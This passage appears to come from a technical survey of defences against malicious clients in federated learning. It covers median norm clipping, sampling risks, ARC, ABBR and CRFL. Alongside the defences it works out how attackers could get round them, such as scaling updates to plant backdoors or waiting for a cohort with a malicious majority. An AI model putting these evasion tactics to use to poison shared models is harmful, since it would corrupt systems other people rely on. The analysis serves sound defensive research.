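If fewer than half of the cohort is malicious, the median norm lies between the smallest and the largest honest norm. Suppose the cohort has an odd number of clients, 2m + 1, so that the median is the (m + 1)th smallest norm. At most m clients are malicious, so at least m + 1 are honest. If the median were larger than every honest norm, at least m + 1 norms would lie below it, but at most m can. By the same argument, the median can't be smaller than every honest norm.

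In a cohort of even size n = 2m, a malicious minority has at most m − 1 clients, which again leaves at least m + 1 honest ones. Each of the two middle norms has at most m others on either side, so both lie within the range of the honest norms, and so does their average.

The proof holds for any distribution of honest norms, even if the malicious clients know every honest norm and coordinate perfectly. Lycklama and colleagues infer that in systems that hide individual updates from the server, clients can report their own norms and the server can take the median without checking the reports cryptographically. A false report does no extra harm because the proof already allows malicious clients to choose any norm. The server still needs proof that each update stays within the resulting bound.

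*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* puts the guarantee more strongly, arguing that a malicious minority is "unable to control the median norm". A minority can't choose any value it likes, but it can choose within a range. Call the number of malicious clients f and sort the honest norms from smallest to largest. For an odd cohort of 2m + 1:

- If all the malicious clients send very long updates, they take the top f places, and the median is the (m + 1)th smallest honest norm.
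- If they all send updates of almost no length, they take the bottom f places, and the median is the (m + 1 − f)th smallest honest norm.
- If they all send the same norm somewhere between these two, the median is exactly that norm.

The attacker can reach the top of the range without knowing any honest norm, because any very large norm is enough. The table below adds different numbers of malicious clients to the seven honest ones from the example.

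| Malicious clients | Cohort size | Malicious share | Lowest possible median | Highest possible median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 22% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11 | 36% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 13 | 46% | 0.6 | 1.4 |

With six malicious clients, f equals m, and the median can be at most the largest honest norm. In a large cohort with a malicious share p, the attacker can raise the median to the 0.5/(1 − p) quantile of the honest norms. That is about the 56th percentile if 10% of clients are malicious, the 63rd if 20% are, and the 83rd if 40% are.

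How much this matters depends on how much honest norms differ. It hardly matters in the example, because a bound of 1.4 isn't much looser than one of 1.0. But if the client with norm 1.4 had a much larger dataset and sent an update of norm 14, six malicious clients could raise the bound to 14, while four could still raise it only to 1.2. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the malicious share is near one half and a few honest clients send unusually large updates.

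### When the cohort has a malicious majority

The proof requires an honest majority in the cohort. An honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee this, because the server draws each cohort at random and will sometimes draw too many malicious clients.

Suppose 20% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws a cohort of ten clients per round. The number of malicious clients in a cohort follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of drawing five or more is about 3.3%. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such cohort is 1 − 0.967¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. If the server takes the lower middle value as its median, the attacker needs six of the ten, which has a chance of 0.64% per round and 47% over 100 rounds.

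Small populations are only a little safer. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, the chance of drawing five or more malicious clients is 2.5% in any one round and 92% in at least one of 100 rounds.

One such round can be enough to replace the model. Suppose five honest clients send updates of norm 1, and five malicious clients each send 3u, where u is a backdoored update of norm 1. The two middle norms are 1 and 3, so the median is 2. The server clips each malicious update to 2u, and together they contribute 5 × 2u/10 = u. The attacker has therefore replaced the model using updates only three times the normal length. It can send 3u in every round while it waits for a favourable cohort, because in the other rounds the server clips 3u to about u.

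The table gives the chance that at least half of a cohort is malicious. Larger cohorts reduce this risk quickly, unless the malicious share of all clients is close to one half.

| Malicious share of population | Cohort of 10 | Cohort of 30 | Cohort of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006% | under one in a billion | under one in a billion |
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.02% | under one in a billion |
| 40% | 37% | 18% | 2.7% |

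The honest-majority premise is safe for a phone keyboard system that draws hundreds of clients per round and has a few infected devices, but it can fail in cohorts of ten, the standard setting in backdoor experiments. Defences such as FLAME claim to tolerate any malicious share below one half, and that limit applies to the share in each cohort.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* has all clients take part in every round to avoid sampling a malicious majority. That is practical with the 20 clients in its experiments but not with millions. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) proposes a safeguard for rounds that do have a malicious majority, in which the server also clips the combined update. The operator sets the limit independently of the clients' norms, so a malicious majority can't raise it. The majority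 can still choose the direction of the step, and a strict limit slows honest training. The method tries to make up for the slowdown by also training on data that the server holds.

### Using norms from earlier rounds

A defence can also withstand a round with too many malicious clients if it computes the reference norm from more than one round. ClippedClustering, from *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, clips to the median of all past norms. After 100 rounds with ten clients each, that median covers 1,000 norms. If 20% of clients are malicious, about 200 of these norms come from them, and one round with five malicious clients barely changes the median.

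The drawback of the historical median is that it lags behind the norms of honest updates as they fall. If these norms fall steadily from 2 to 0.5 during training, the historical median ends at about 1.25, which is 2.5 times the honest norm at that point.

ClippedClustering also helps show what clipping to a median contributes. After clipping, it groups the updates by direction and averages the largest group. Clipping doesn't change directions, so it doesn't affect the grouping, and comparing the method with and without clipping comes close to isolating the effect of the norm limit. The experiments trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious, under attacks that aim to ruin accuracy. In one attack, the malicious clients sent the average honest update reversed and multiplied by 100. Accuracy fell to 10% without clipping, the level of random guessing, but was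 78% with clipping, compared with 80% when there was no attack. An attack that used random noise in the malicious updates gave almost the same result.

The benefit was smaller when the clients had very different data. Under the reversal attack, accuracy was then 31% with clipping and 10% without it, compared with about 62% with no attack. Clipping also made some results worse. When the clients had similar data and the malicious ones only mislabelled their training data, accuracy was 63% with clipping and 76% without it. A norm limit helps most against attacks that depend on long updates, and mislabelled data alone doesn't produce updates nearly as long.

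Andrew and colleagues use a method with a much shorter memory, which they developed for differential privacy. The server keeps a running estimate of a chosen quantile of the norms. (The 0.8 quantile, for example, is the value that 80% of norms do not exceed, and the median is the 0.5 quantile.) To update it, the server only needs to know how many clients were within the current bound. An implementation for Flower, an open-source library for federated learning, appears in Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.dp_adaptive_clipping*. With the default settings, and leaving out the noise that protects privacy, the rule is:

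new bound = old bound × exp(−0.2 × (share of clients within the old bound − 0.5))

The bound falls when more than half of the clients' update norms are within it and rises when fewer than half are, so it settles at the median norm.

This rule limits the damage from one bad cohort because each client reports only whether its update exceeds the bound. An update of norm 100 raises the bound no more than one that exceeds it slightly. Even if all ten clients in a cohort are malicious and send very long updates, the bound rises by about 10.5%, a factor of exp(0.1). If five are malicious and the honest ones split evenly around the bound, it rises by about 5%, whereas the ordinary median would jump to about half the malicious norm.

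Persistent attackers can still shift the estimate. If 20% of clients always exceed the bound, the estimate settles where half of all clients, and therefore 62.5% of the honest ones, are within it. The median of a single large cohort would settle at the same point. If more than half of the clients are persistently malicious, the estimate still rises without limit, but more slowly.

Slow adjustment is also a problem at the start of training. Flower's default starting bound is 0.1, so if honest norms are around 1, the bound needs at least 23 rounds to reach them. Until then, the server shrinks every honest update severely.

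Clipping updates to the previous round's median norm is a worse defence than clipping them to the current round's. *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026) uses the previous round's median, which is harmless when the goal is privacy. But when the goal is to stop attackers, a cohort with a malicious majority would set a huge threshold for the next cohort. With 20% malicious clients and cohorts of ten, the next cohort has an 89% chance of including at least one malicious client, which could then replace the model on its own.

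### Higher quantiles, lower quantiles and trimmed means

Scaling to the median shortens about half of the honest updates, and a higher quantile would shorten fewer. Google's library TensorFlow Federated includes an adaptive clipping method that tracks the 0.8 quantile. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* explains that the choice of quantile seems to matter little in practice if the learning rates are tuned well, but that a very low quantile may require a higher server learning rate.

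This advice is reasonable for accidental outliers, such as a few faulty phones, but weaker against attackers. In the cohort of ten, the 0.8 quantile is the eighth smallest norm. The three malicious clients who send 100 have the three largest norms, so the bound is 100. If 20% of the population is malicious, 32% of cohorts of ten contain three or more malicious clients. Tracking the quantile across rounds slows the failure but doesn't prevent it. If 30% of clients always exceed the bound, at most 70% are ever within it, below the 80% target. The bound then rises by at least 2% per round and doubles every 35 rounds or so.

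An excessive bound does more harm than a tiny one, which is a reason to use a quantile below the median. The 0.3 quantile would resist being pushed up until about 70% of the cohort was malicious, so it would also hold in most rounds where the server happens to sample many malicious clients. But the server would clip about 70% of honest updates, and 30% of the clients could stall training by sending zeros. A lower quantile may well be a better choice than the median where cohorts are small and the operator can detect stalled training. Some rules, such as the clipping method ARC, choose the rank based on the assumed number of malicious clients.

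The theory of quantile clipping also doesn't single out the median. According to *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024), Merad and Gaïffas introduced clipping at an arbitrary quantile for training with corrupted data, though they clipped gradients rather than client updates. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* gives an example in which any fixed quantile can leave a permanent bias, and shows that changing the quantile over time can control it. But if the change means that the server clips fewer updates as training proceeds, it weakens the defence. Once the server clips only the longest tenth, an attacker who controls slightly more than a tenth of the cohort can set the bound.

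A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The server drops the t largest and t smallest norms and averages the rest. If t is 3 in the example with three norms of 100, the remaining norms are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, and their mean is 1.175. If t is 2, one norm of 100 remains and the mean is 17.6. Choosing t therefore requires knowing how many malicious clients to expect.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse this problem for rules that aggregate the updates themselves. They prove that underestimating the number of Byzantine clients, which may send anything, can make the result arbitrarily bad. Overestimating is safer but raises the guaranteed error. If n clients include f malicious ones and the server prepares for t, the guaranteed error is at least proportional to t/(n − f − t). This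 error is the squared distance from the honest average, relative to the spread of the honest updates. With ten clients and no attackers, preparing for four instead of one raises the fraction from 1/9 to 2/3.

The median is the trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible. With ten norms, trimming t = 4 from each end leaves the middle two, and their mean is the median. The median needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but by this reasoning it should be the least accurate choice when few clients are malicious.

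That is a serious problem for a rule that replaces the average, but a much smaller one for a rule that only limits the length of updates. An error in the aggregate goes straight into the model, while a slightly wrong reference norm only changes how much the server shrinks some updates. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* tested both uses of a median on CIFAR-10 without any attack, with very different data on each client and one training step per round. The plain average reached 81% accuracy, and the coordinate-wise median reached 10%, no better than guessing. ClippedClustering, which uses the median only for the norm limit, reached 77%.

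### ABBR's second bound

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines the median with the minimum. Its system, ABBR, filters out suspicious updates while two servers keep the updates encrypted. To make this practical, ABBR compares compressed updates, but the compression can cause the filter to accept a malicious one. A limit on update norms is meant to reduce the harm from such mistakes.

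ABBR computes the median norm S₁ and the minimum norm S₂. It leaves an accepted update unchanged if its norm is at most S₁, and otherwise scales it down to norm S₂. The researchers reason that honest updates that pass the filter are usually shorter than the median, so a malicious update shrunk only to the median could still be longer than many of them.

In the example with three norms of 100, S₁ is 1.15 and S₂ is 0.6. If the filter accepts everything, each malicious update shrinks to 0.6 instead of 1.15, which nearly halves the attackers' influence. But the two longest honest updates, of norm 1.2 and 1.4, also shrink to 0.6, which makes them as short as the shortest honest update, while the one of norm 1.1 is unchanged. When nobody is malicious, about half of the honest clients have their updates shortened in this way.

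An attacker who knows the rule can avoid most of the penalty. If all three malicious clients send updates with norm 1.1, the median is 1.1 and the server does not change them. Each update keeps its norm of 1.1, compared with 1.15 under ordinary median clipping.

The minimum also brings back the stalling attack in a milder form. ABBR computes both statistics over all updates, including those the filter rejects, as FLAME does for its median. This is harmless for the median, but a single rejected update of almost no length sets S₂ to almost zero. If the three malicious clients send updates of nearly zero length, S₁ is 0.85, and the five honest updates above it shrink to almost nothing. Only the honest updates of norm 0.6 and 0.8 keep their length, which leaves a fifth of the honest clients' total length.

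Zhang, Fang and colleagues report large gains from adding ABBR to FoolsGold, a filter that accepted every malicious update in their tests. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of each cohort malicious, ABBR reduced the success rate of one backdoor attack from 92% to 2.7%, and that of another, which uses rare inputs, from 88% to 9%. But they compared it with FoolsGold without any norm limit, so the results don't separate the effect of using the minimum from that of clipping in general. FLAME already clips to the median, and adding ABBR to it reduced the first attack's success rate only from 2.1% to 1.9%. FLAME's filter had probably already removed most of the malicious updates, so neither bound would have much effect.

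### What federated learning libraries use by default

Median scaling is not the default in OpenFL or TensorFlow Federated. OpenFL's *Supported aggregation algorithms* lists federated averaging as the default, weighted by the relative size of each client's data. TensorFlow Federated also uses a plain weighted average unless the operator specifies another method, and by default it weights clients by their number of examples, according to TensorFlow's *build weighted fed avg*.

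TensorFlow Federated's optional "robust aggregator" clips updates to a running estimate of the 0.8 quantile of their norms and replaces extremely large updates with zeros. The zeroing threshold is twice the running estimate of the 0.98 quantile, plus 1, so it keeps rising if more than 2% of clients persistently send oversized updates. The stated purpose is robustness to data corruption and outliers, a more modest aim than stopping attackers. Weighted averaging is also on by default, so a client can still gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

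Flower comes closest to median scaling, since its adaptive clipping targets the median by default. The clipping is an optional addition to an aggregation method such as federated averaging, and its stated purpose is differential privacy, so it normally also adds noise to the result. In one version, the server measures and clips the updates. The other relies on clients to clip their own updates and report whether they were within the bound, so it is no defence against malicious clients. Whichever statistic is used, the server-side version returns no new model for a round if any client in the cohort fails, so a malicious client can stall training by failing on purpose.

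## What a limit on update size guarantees

After median scaling, the malicious clients can move the average only so far in one round. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. So if f of the n updates are malicious, no update is longer than S and all clients have equal weight, the malicious updates contribute at most

fS/n

to the average. With S = 1 and five malicious clients in a cohort of 100, the limit is 0.05. The five reach it only if they all send updates of norm 1 or more in the same direction.

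This guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the model's error, the clients' data or the attacker's knowledge. It holds for neural networks, which many convergence proofs don't cover.

The malicious clients also take places that honest clients could have filled, so the harm can be twice fS/n. Let h be the average honest update and b the average malicious one. The overall average is h + (f/n)(b − h), and b − h has length at most 2S, so the overall average can lie up to 2fS/n from h, or 0.1 in the example.

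The bound holds even when most of the cohort is malicious, as long as the malicious clients can't raise S. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests this case. Whenever malicious clients had a majority, they sent the difference between the starting model and the current one, to undo all the training so far. Without clipping, training did not converge, because no aggregation rule can withstand a malicious majority. With clipping, it reached the exact solution, because a bad round could undo only a limited amount of progress. The same source cautions that other attacks might hurt the clipped method more than the unclipped one.

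### Small contributions add up

The limit applies to each round separately, so over T rounds the malicious clients can move the model by up to TfS/n. At 0.05 per round, they need 20 rounds to move it as far as one honest update of norm 1 would, if nothing moves it back.

Larger cohorts don't lower the average limit per round. If 5% of all clients are malicious, they make up 5% of a cohort on average, whether it has 20 clients or 2,000, so the average limit is 0.05 × S in both cases.

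Whether the attacker's contributions add up depends on the honest clients. Suppose honest training removes a share r of the displacement that the attacker has built up in every round. The displacement grows until each round removes the 0.05 that the attacker adds, so it levels off at 0.05/r. That is 0.5 if r is 10% and 5 if r is 1%. If honest training never corrects the backdoor, the displacement grows without limit. A backdoor on inputs that honest clients rarely see is close to this last case, and in experiments attackers have injected backdoors slowly in this way.

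A falling median also limits the total. If S starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per round, the limits for all future rounds add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5. But norms often level off, as they did in Google's keyboard models, and the total then keeps growing.

### Aligned updates outweigh their number

Five malicious clients in a cohort of 100 have 5% of the influence only if all the updates point the same way. Honest updates are often almost perpendicular to one another, so most of their length cancels in the average. If 95 honest updates have norm 1 and are exactly perpendicular, their contribution to the average has length √95/100, or about 0.0975. Five identical malicious updates of norm 1 contribute a length of 0.05, about half as much.

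In general, f identical updates contribute f/n and n − f perpendicular ones contribute √(n − f)/n. These are equal when f is roughly √n, which is about 10 malicious clients in a cohort of 100, about 31 in a cohort of 1,000 and about 100 in a cohort of 10,000. The share of malicious clients needed to match the honest ones therefore falls from about 10% to 1% as the cohort grows from 100 to 10,000.

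If honest updates are also perpendicular from one round to the next, their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the total of malicious updates that always point in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example, the malicious total overtakes the honest one in the fourth round.

Honest updates would not be exactly perpendicular, because clients with nothing in common could not train a useful model together. Suppose instead that a tenth of each honest update's length lies along a shared direction. The honest clients then contribute 0.095 in that direction every round, almost twice what the five attackers can contribute in theirs. That protects the main task but doesn't remove the backdoor, because the attacker needs progress only in its own direction, where honest updates may contribute nothing.

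### A formal standard for robust aggregation

Researchers who study robust aggregation usually judge a rule by how close its output is to the average of the honest updates. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, define a standard called (f, κ)-robustness. A rule meets it if, for any n vectors and any choice of n − f of them as the honest ones,

‖output − h‖² ≤ κ × V

Here h is the average of the honest vectors and V is their variance, the average squared distance from h. κ (kappa) must be fixed in advance. The inequality must hold for every choice of honest vectors because the server doesn't know which ones they are.

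No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, if eight of ten clients send 0 and two send 1, the server may have to allow for two of the ten being malicious. If the two who sent 1 are malicious, the honest variance is zero, so the output must be exactly 0. But the malicious clients might instead be two of those who sent 0. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is a third of the variance and equals the bound f/(n − 2f) = 2/6.

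Allouah and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for (f, κ)-robust rules. If clients send full gradients and the server uses such a rule, training reaches a model at which the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that goes to zero as the number of steps grows. G² bounds how much the honest clients' gradients differ from their average. Some error is unavoidable when clients' data differ, because no method can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/n) × G² on every such problem.

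Several well-known rules meet the standard with different values of κ. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Its κ shrinks towards zero as the share of malicious clients does. For the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and Krum (which picks the update closest to its neighbours), κ stays at around 1 or more even if only one client in a thousand is malicious.

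Allouah and colleagues' remedy is nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying one of these rules, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. This makes the honest updates more alike and gives all of these rules a κ proportional to f/n when the malicious share is well below one half.

### Averaging after median scaling fails the standard

Suppose every honest client sends the same vector x, and every malicious client sends −x. All n norms are equal, so the median is ‖x‖, and neither clipping nor rescaling changes anything. The server computes

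((n − f)x − fx)/n = (n − 2f)x/n

The honest average is x and the honest variance is zero, so an (f, κ)-robust rule would have to return exactly x. With ten clients, two of them malicious, median scaling followed by averaging returns 0.6x, so it is not (f, κ)-robust for any κ. The distance from x is 2f‖x‖/n, so this attack also reaches the limit of 2fS/n derived above.

In this case, failing the standard slows training but does not misdirect it, because the result still points in the direction of x. If the malicious clients send something other than −x, scaling still limits each of their updates to length ‖x‖, so the average always keeps a component of at least (1 − 2f/n)‖x‖ along x. If the honest clients all share one best model, x shrinks to zero as training approaches it, and so does the limit on the malicious updates. With small enough steps, training still reaches that model.

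Median scaling can also do much better than the standard requires. Suppose the honest updates all have norm 1 but cancel, so that h = 0 and V = 1. The malicious clients can then move the average by at most f/n, so the squared error is at most 0.04 when two of ten clients are malicious. Even the best (f, κ)-robust rule cannot guarantee an error below 0.33 across all inputs with V = 1.

Both results occur because median scaling measures an update's length from zero, not from the honest average. It allows a large error when the honest updates are long and point the same way, and only a small one when they cancel out. But the second example holds only if the honest norms are equal. When a minority of honest clients send longer updates than the rest, clipping also adds bias, as it did for the three clients whose best value was 10.

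### Capping the largest norms by rank

The argument that malicious updates must shrink along with honest ones appears in Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*. They study clients that send gradients to a server that knows an upper limit f on the number of malicious clients. They propose two rules:

- Norm filtering drops the f gradients with the largest norms and adds up the rest.
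- Norm-cap filtering keeps all the gradients but shrinks the f largest to the norm of the next largest.

Norm filtering ensures that no surviving malicious gradient is longer than every honest one. If a malicious gradient survives, at most f − 1 of the f gradients the server dropped were malicious. At least one dropped gradient was therefore honest, and it was at least as long as the survivor. The same reasoning applies to the cap.

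Gupta and Vaidya assume that one model is best for every honest client. In linear regression, this means all honest data fit the same line without noise. All honest gradients are zero at that model, so any surviving malicious gradient must be zero there too.

The tolerable share of malicious clients depends on two rates. Let μ be the fastest rate at which any honest client's gradient can grow with distance from the best model, and γ the slowest rate at which the average gradient of any n − 2f honest clients grows. Training converges if

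norm filtering: f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ)

norm-cap filtering: f/n < 1/(2 + μ/γ − γ/μ)

When the two rates, μ and γ, are equal, filtering tolerates just under a third of clients being malicious, and capping tolerates just under half. The advantage of capping shrinks on harder problems. If μ is four times γ, the limits are 16.7% for filtering and 17.4% for capping. The 2019 manuscript leaves the proof for capping to a later revision.

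Gupta and Vaidya tested norm filtering on a problem with two parameters and six clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client knew the correct parameters and sent a gradient pointing towards them, so that the server, which subtracts gradients, would step away from them. The gradient's norm equalled the second largest honest norm, so that the filter would not remove it. Training still converged to the correct parameters.

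They also suggest, without proof, scaling every nonzero gradient to the same norm, which is effectively rescaling. They expect this to tolerate more malicious clients because it lengthens short honest gradients.

None of these guarantees applies to neural networks, where the error is not bowl-shaped and clients rarely share one best model. Allouah and colleagues note that comparative gradient elimination, a later rule based on gradient norms, lacks a convergence guarantee even when all clients have similar data.

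### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) extends capping by rank to the general case. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (ICLR 2025), which introduced ARC, investigates why clipping updates before a robust aggregation rule sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

They first prove that clipping to a fixed bound C always destroys (f, κ)-robustness, whichever aggregation rule follows it. If every honest client sends the same vector x, with norm 2C, the honest variance is zero, so a robust output must equal x. But clipping halves every honest update, and a robust rule that receives n − f copies of x/2 returns x/2, so robustness fails even if the malicious clients do nothing.

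This lemma applies to systems that researchers still propose. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a framework for banks and hospitals, clips every update to one fixed norm and then takes the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The trimmed mean is (f, κ)-robust on its own but not after this clipping. The fixed bound provides privacy, so it cannot be removed.

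A bound that depends on the updates themselves can avoid the problem. A second lemma shows that clipping preserves robustness whenever it leaves at least one honest update unclipped. In that case κ increases by at most

(honest updates clipped) / (honest updates not clipped)

The unclipped honest update matters because its norm is at most C. If the honest average is much longer than C, this update must lie far from it, so the variance of the honest updates is large enough to bound the clipping error. If the server clips every honest update, they can all be identical, so their variance can be zero and would not bound the error.

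ARC therefore has to clip fewer than n − f updates. It takes the k largest and shrinks them to the norm of the next largest, with

k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The researchers chose this form so that the server clips more updates when it expects more attackers. Their proof works for any multiplier from 0 to 2 in place of the 2, and they chose 2 because it gave the best results in experiments.

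In the cohort from the previous section, seven honest clients sent updates with norms from 0.6 to 1.4, and three malicious clients sent updates with norm 100. For f = 3, k is ⌊4.2⌋ = 4, so ARC clips the four largest updates to the fifth largest norm, 1.2. Norm-cap filtering would clip the three malicious updates to 1.4. For comparison, the median norm is 1.15.

The main theorem follows directly from the second lemma. At most 2(f/n)(n − f) honest updates are clipped, which leaves at least (n − f)(n − 2f)/n unclipped. Dividing one by the other gives 2f/(n − 2f). If a rule is (f, κ)-robust, then the same rule after ARC is robust with the constant

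κ + 2f/(n − 2f)

Since κ is never below f/(n − 2f), ARC at most triples it.

### How ARC approaches the median

ARC clips about 2p(1 − p) of the updates, where p is the malicious share that the server prepares for. This is 18% for p = 10%, 32% for 20%, 42% for 30% and 48% for 40%. As p approaches one half, the clipped share also approaches one half, and the bound approaches the median norm.

The second lemma also covers clipping to the median, because a malicious minority can't push the median below every honest norm. The table compares the two bounds for a cohort of eleven clients. The last two columns give the lemma's upper bound on how much clipping can add to κ.

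| Malicious clients | Updates ARC clips | Updates median clips | Added to κ by ARC | Added to κ by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Clipping to the median before a robust rule keeps the guarantee, but with a penalty of about 1 even when almost no clients are malicious. ARC's penalty shrinks as the number of attackers falls. With four or more attackers, the two methods are identical for this cohort size.

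In return, ARC needs a correct estimate of f, because k + 1 attackers can push its bound arbitrarily high. With a cohort of ten and f = 2, that takes four malicious clients, compared with three for norm-cap filtering and five for the median. If 20% of a large population is malicious, a random cohort of ten contains at least four malicious clients 12% of the time. A server that samples small cohorts should therefore set f well above the expected number of attackers, which brings ARC's bound closer to the median anyway.

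### Why ARC needs a robust rule after it

ARC's theorem adds a penalty to the κ of the aggregation rule applied after clipping. Plain averaging has no finite κ, so ARC cannot make it robust. In the earlier counterexample all the norms are equal, so neither ARC nor scaling to the median norm changes any update. Averaging still returns (n − 2f)x/n, whereas the coordinate-wise median would return x.

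Robust rules benefit from ARC too, because on their own they can return a vector longer than any honest one. Suppose two honest clients send (0, 1) and (1, 0), and a malicious client sends (1, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which has norm 1.41, while both honest updates have norm 1. With f = 1, ARC first shrinks the malicious update to (0.71, 0.71), and the coordinate-wise median then has norm 1. The researchers prove that the output after ARC is never longer than the longest honest update.

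Clipping caps a distant update's influence on the aggregate but never removes it. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, aim to remove the bias this causes in centred clipping. Their aggregate minimises a penalty that grows with squared distance up to a cutoff and then stays constant, so an update beyond the cutoff has no influence. They prove that the rule achieves the best possible order of error when clients' data differ.

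*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Online Resource Allocation* (2025) extends ARC to systems without a central server. Each participant clips its neighbours' messages before applying a rule that discards outliers. It clips only as many messages as it has malicious neighbours, so the clipping rule is closer to Gupta and Vaidya's norm cap than to ARC's formula.

### What the ARC experiments found

The ARC researchers trained image classifiers with up to 39 clients. The clients sent a running average of their gradients after every step, whereas in federated averaging they train for many steps before reporting. The server applied nearest neighbour mixing and a robust rule, with or without applying ARC first. Each result is the model's highest accuracy during training under whichever of five attacks did the most damage.

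ARC helped most when clients held very different data. In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers sorted the images by digit and split them among ten honest clients, so that each saw roughly one digit. A single malicious client held accuracy down to about 15% without clipping, but accuracy stayed above 85% with ARC. When the clients' data differed only moderately, ARC made little difference against three or fewer attackers, but against seven attackers and ten honest clients it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

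On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 clients, ARC raised accuracy from 41% to 67% for the geometric median and from 52% to 68% for the trimmed mean. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 76.5%. When the clients' data differed more, ARC raised the geometric median's accuracy from 16% to 60%, compared with 70% without an attack.

In these CIFAR-10 tests k is 1, because 2 × (1/17) × 16 rounds down to 1. ARC therefore shrank only the longest update, to the length of the second longest, as norm-cap filtering does for f = 1. A median bound would have clipped eight updates. The experiments compare ARC with fixed bounds and no clipping, but not with a median bound, so they support limiting norms by rank but don't show which rank is best.

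The results for individual attacks show where a norm limit helps. In the test below, nine clients, two of them malicious, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| What the malicious clients send | No clipping | Fixed bound of 5 | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest average times the most damaging factor | 43.0 | 76.4 | 79.1 |
| The honest average, reversed | 66.4 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
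| The honest average plus a shift scaled to the honest spread | 47.2 | 47.2 | 51.8 |
| An update trained on wrong labels | 85.9 | 83.6 | 81.5 |
| A copy of one honest client's update | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |

ARC helped most against attackers who sent multiples of the honest average, because that attack relies on the length of the update. It raised accuracy by less than five points against the shifted average, which remained the most damaging attack, and lowered it by about four points when the attackers only mislabelled their data. All five attacks try to reduce accuracy, so the experiments provide no evidence about backdoors.

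The researchers also offer a theorem to explain the gains. If honest gradients are small at the start of training, ARC can reach an error below the lower limit that applies to arbitrary starting points. In support, they found that ARC's advantage disappeared when they multiplied a good set of starting parameters by five, although plain training without attackers also failed from that starting point.

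But the theorem can't explain these results. It guarantees an improvement only for a narrow range of f just below the largest number of attackers any method could tolerate. That range is less than n/1,280 wide, so in systems with fewer than 640 clients it contains at most one value of f. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem matters mainly for large systems.

### CRFL's certificate

ARC guarantees something about the aggregate in each round. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certify the final model's predictions instead. CRFL stands for Certifiably Robust Federated Learning, and it combines clipping with random noise:

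1. In every round, the server averages the client updates and adds the result to the global model as usual.
2. It clips the whole global model, not the client updates, to a norm ρ.
3. It adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every parameter, except after the last round.
4. To classify an input after training, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote.

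Clipping whole models can prevent training from reaching the best solution, so Xie and colleagues raise the clipping limit ρ slightly every round. FLAME, which has its own theorem about noise, clips the client updates instead.

The certificate works because noise hides small differences between models. Suppose two training runs are identical except that some clients poisoned their data in a single round of one run. If the resulting models differ by much less than the noise, their noisy copies will vote almost identically. A large enough majority for one class in the poisoned run then guarantees that the clean run would have chosen the same class. The server can calculate a radius for each input, and the guarantee holds if the trigger the attacker added to its training examples has a norm below that radius.

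The radius is proportional to the noise σ and grows with the margin of the vote. It is inversely proportional to each of the attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which the attacker multiplies its update, its learning rate, its number of training steps and the share of its examples that it poisons.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, one attacker among 20 clients poisoned 5% of its data and multiplied its update by ten, and σ was 0.01. With these settings, if 70% of the noisy copies vote for one class and 10% for the runner-up, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. The trigger in the experiments had a norm of 0.1, well inside this radius. A trigger that changes four pixels from black (0) to white (1) has a norm of 2, which is outside it.

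The certificate depends on conditions that the server doesn't know and can't enforce. If the attacker multiplies its update by 200 instead of 10, the radius drops to about 0.06, and the certificate no longer covers even the faint trigger. CRFL does not limit the multiplier, because it clips the model only after averaging.

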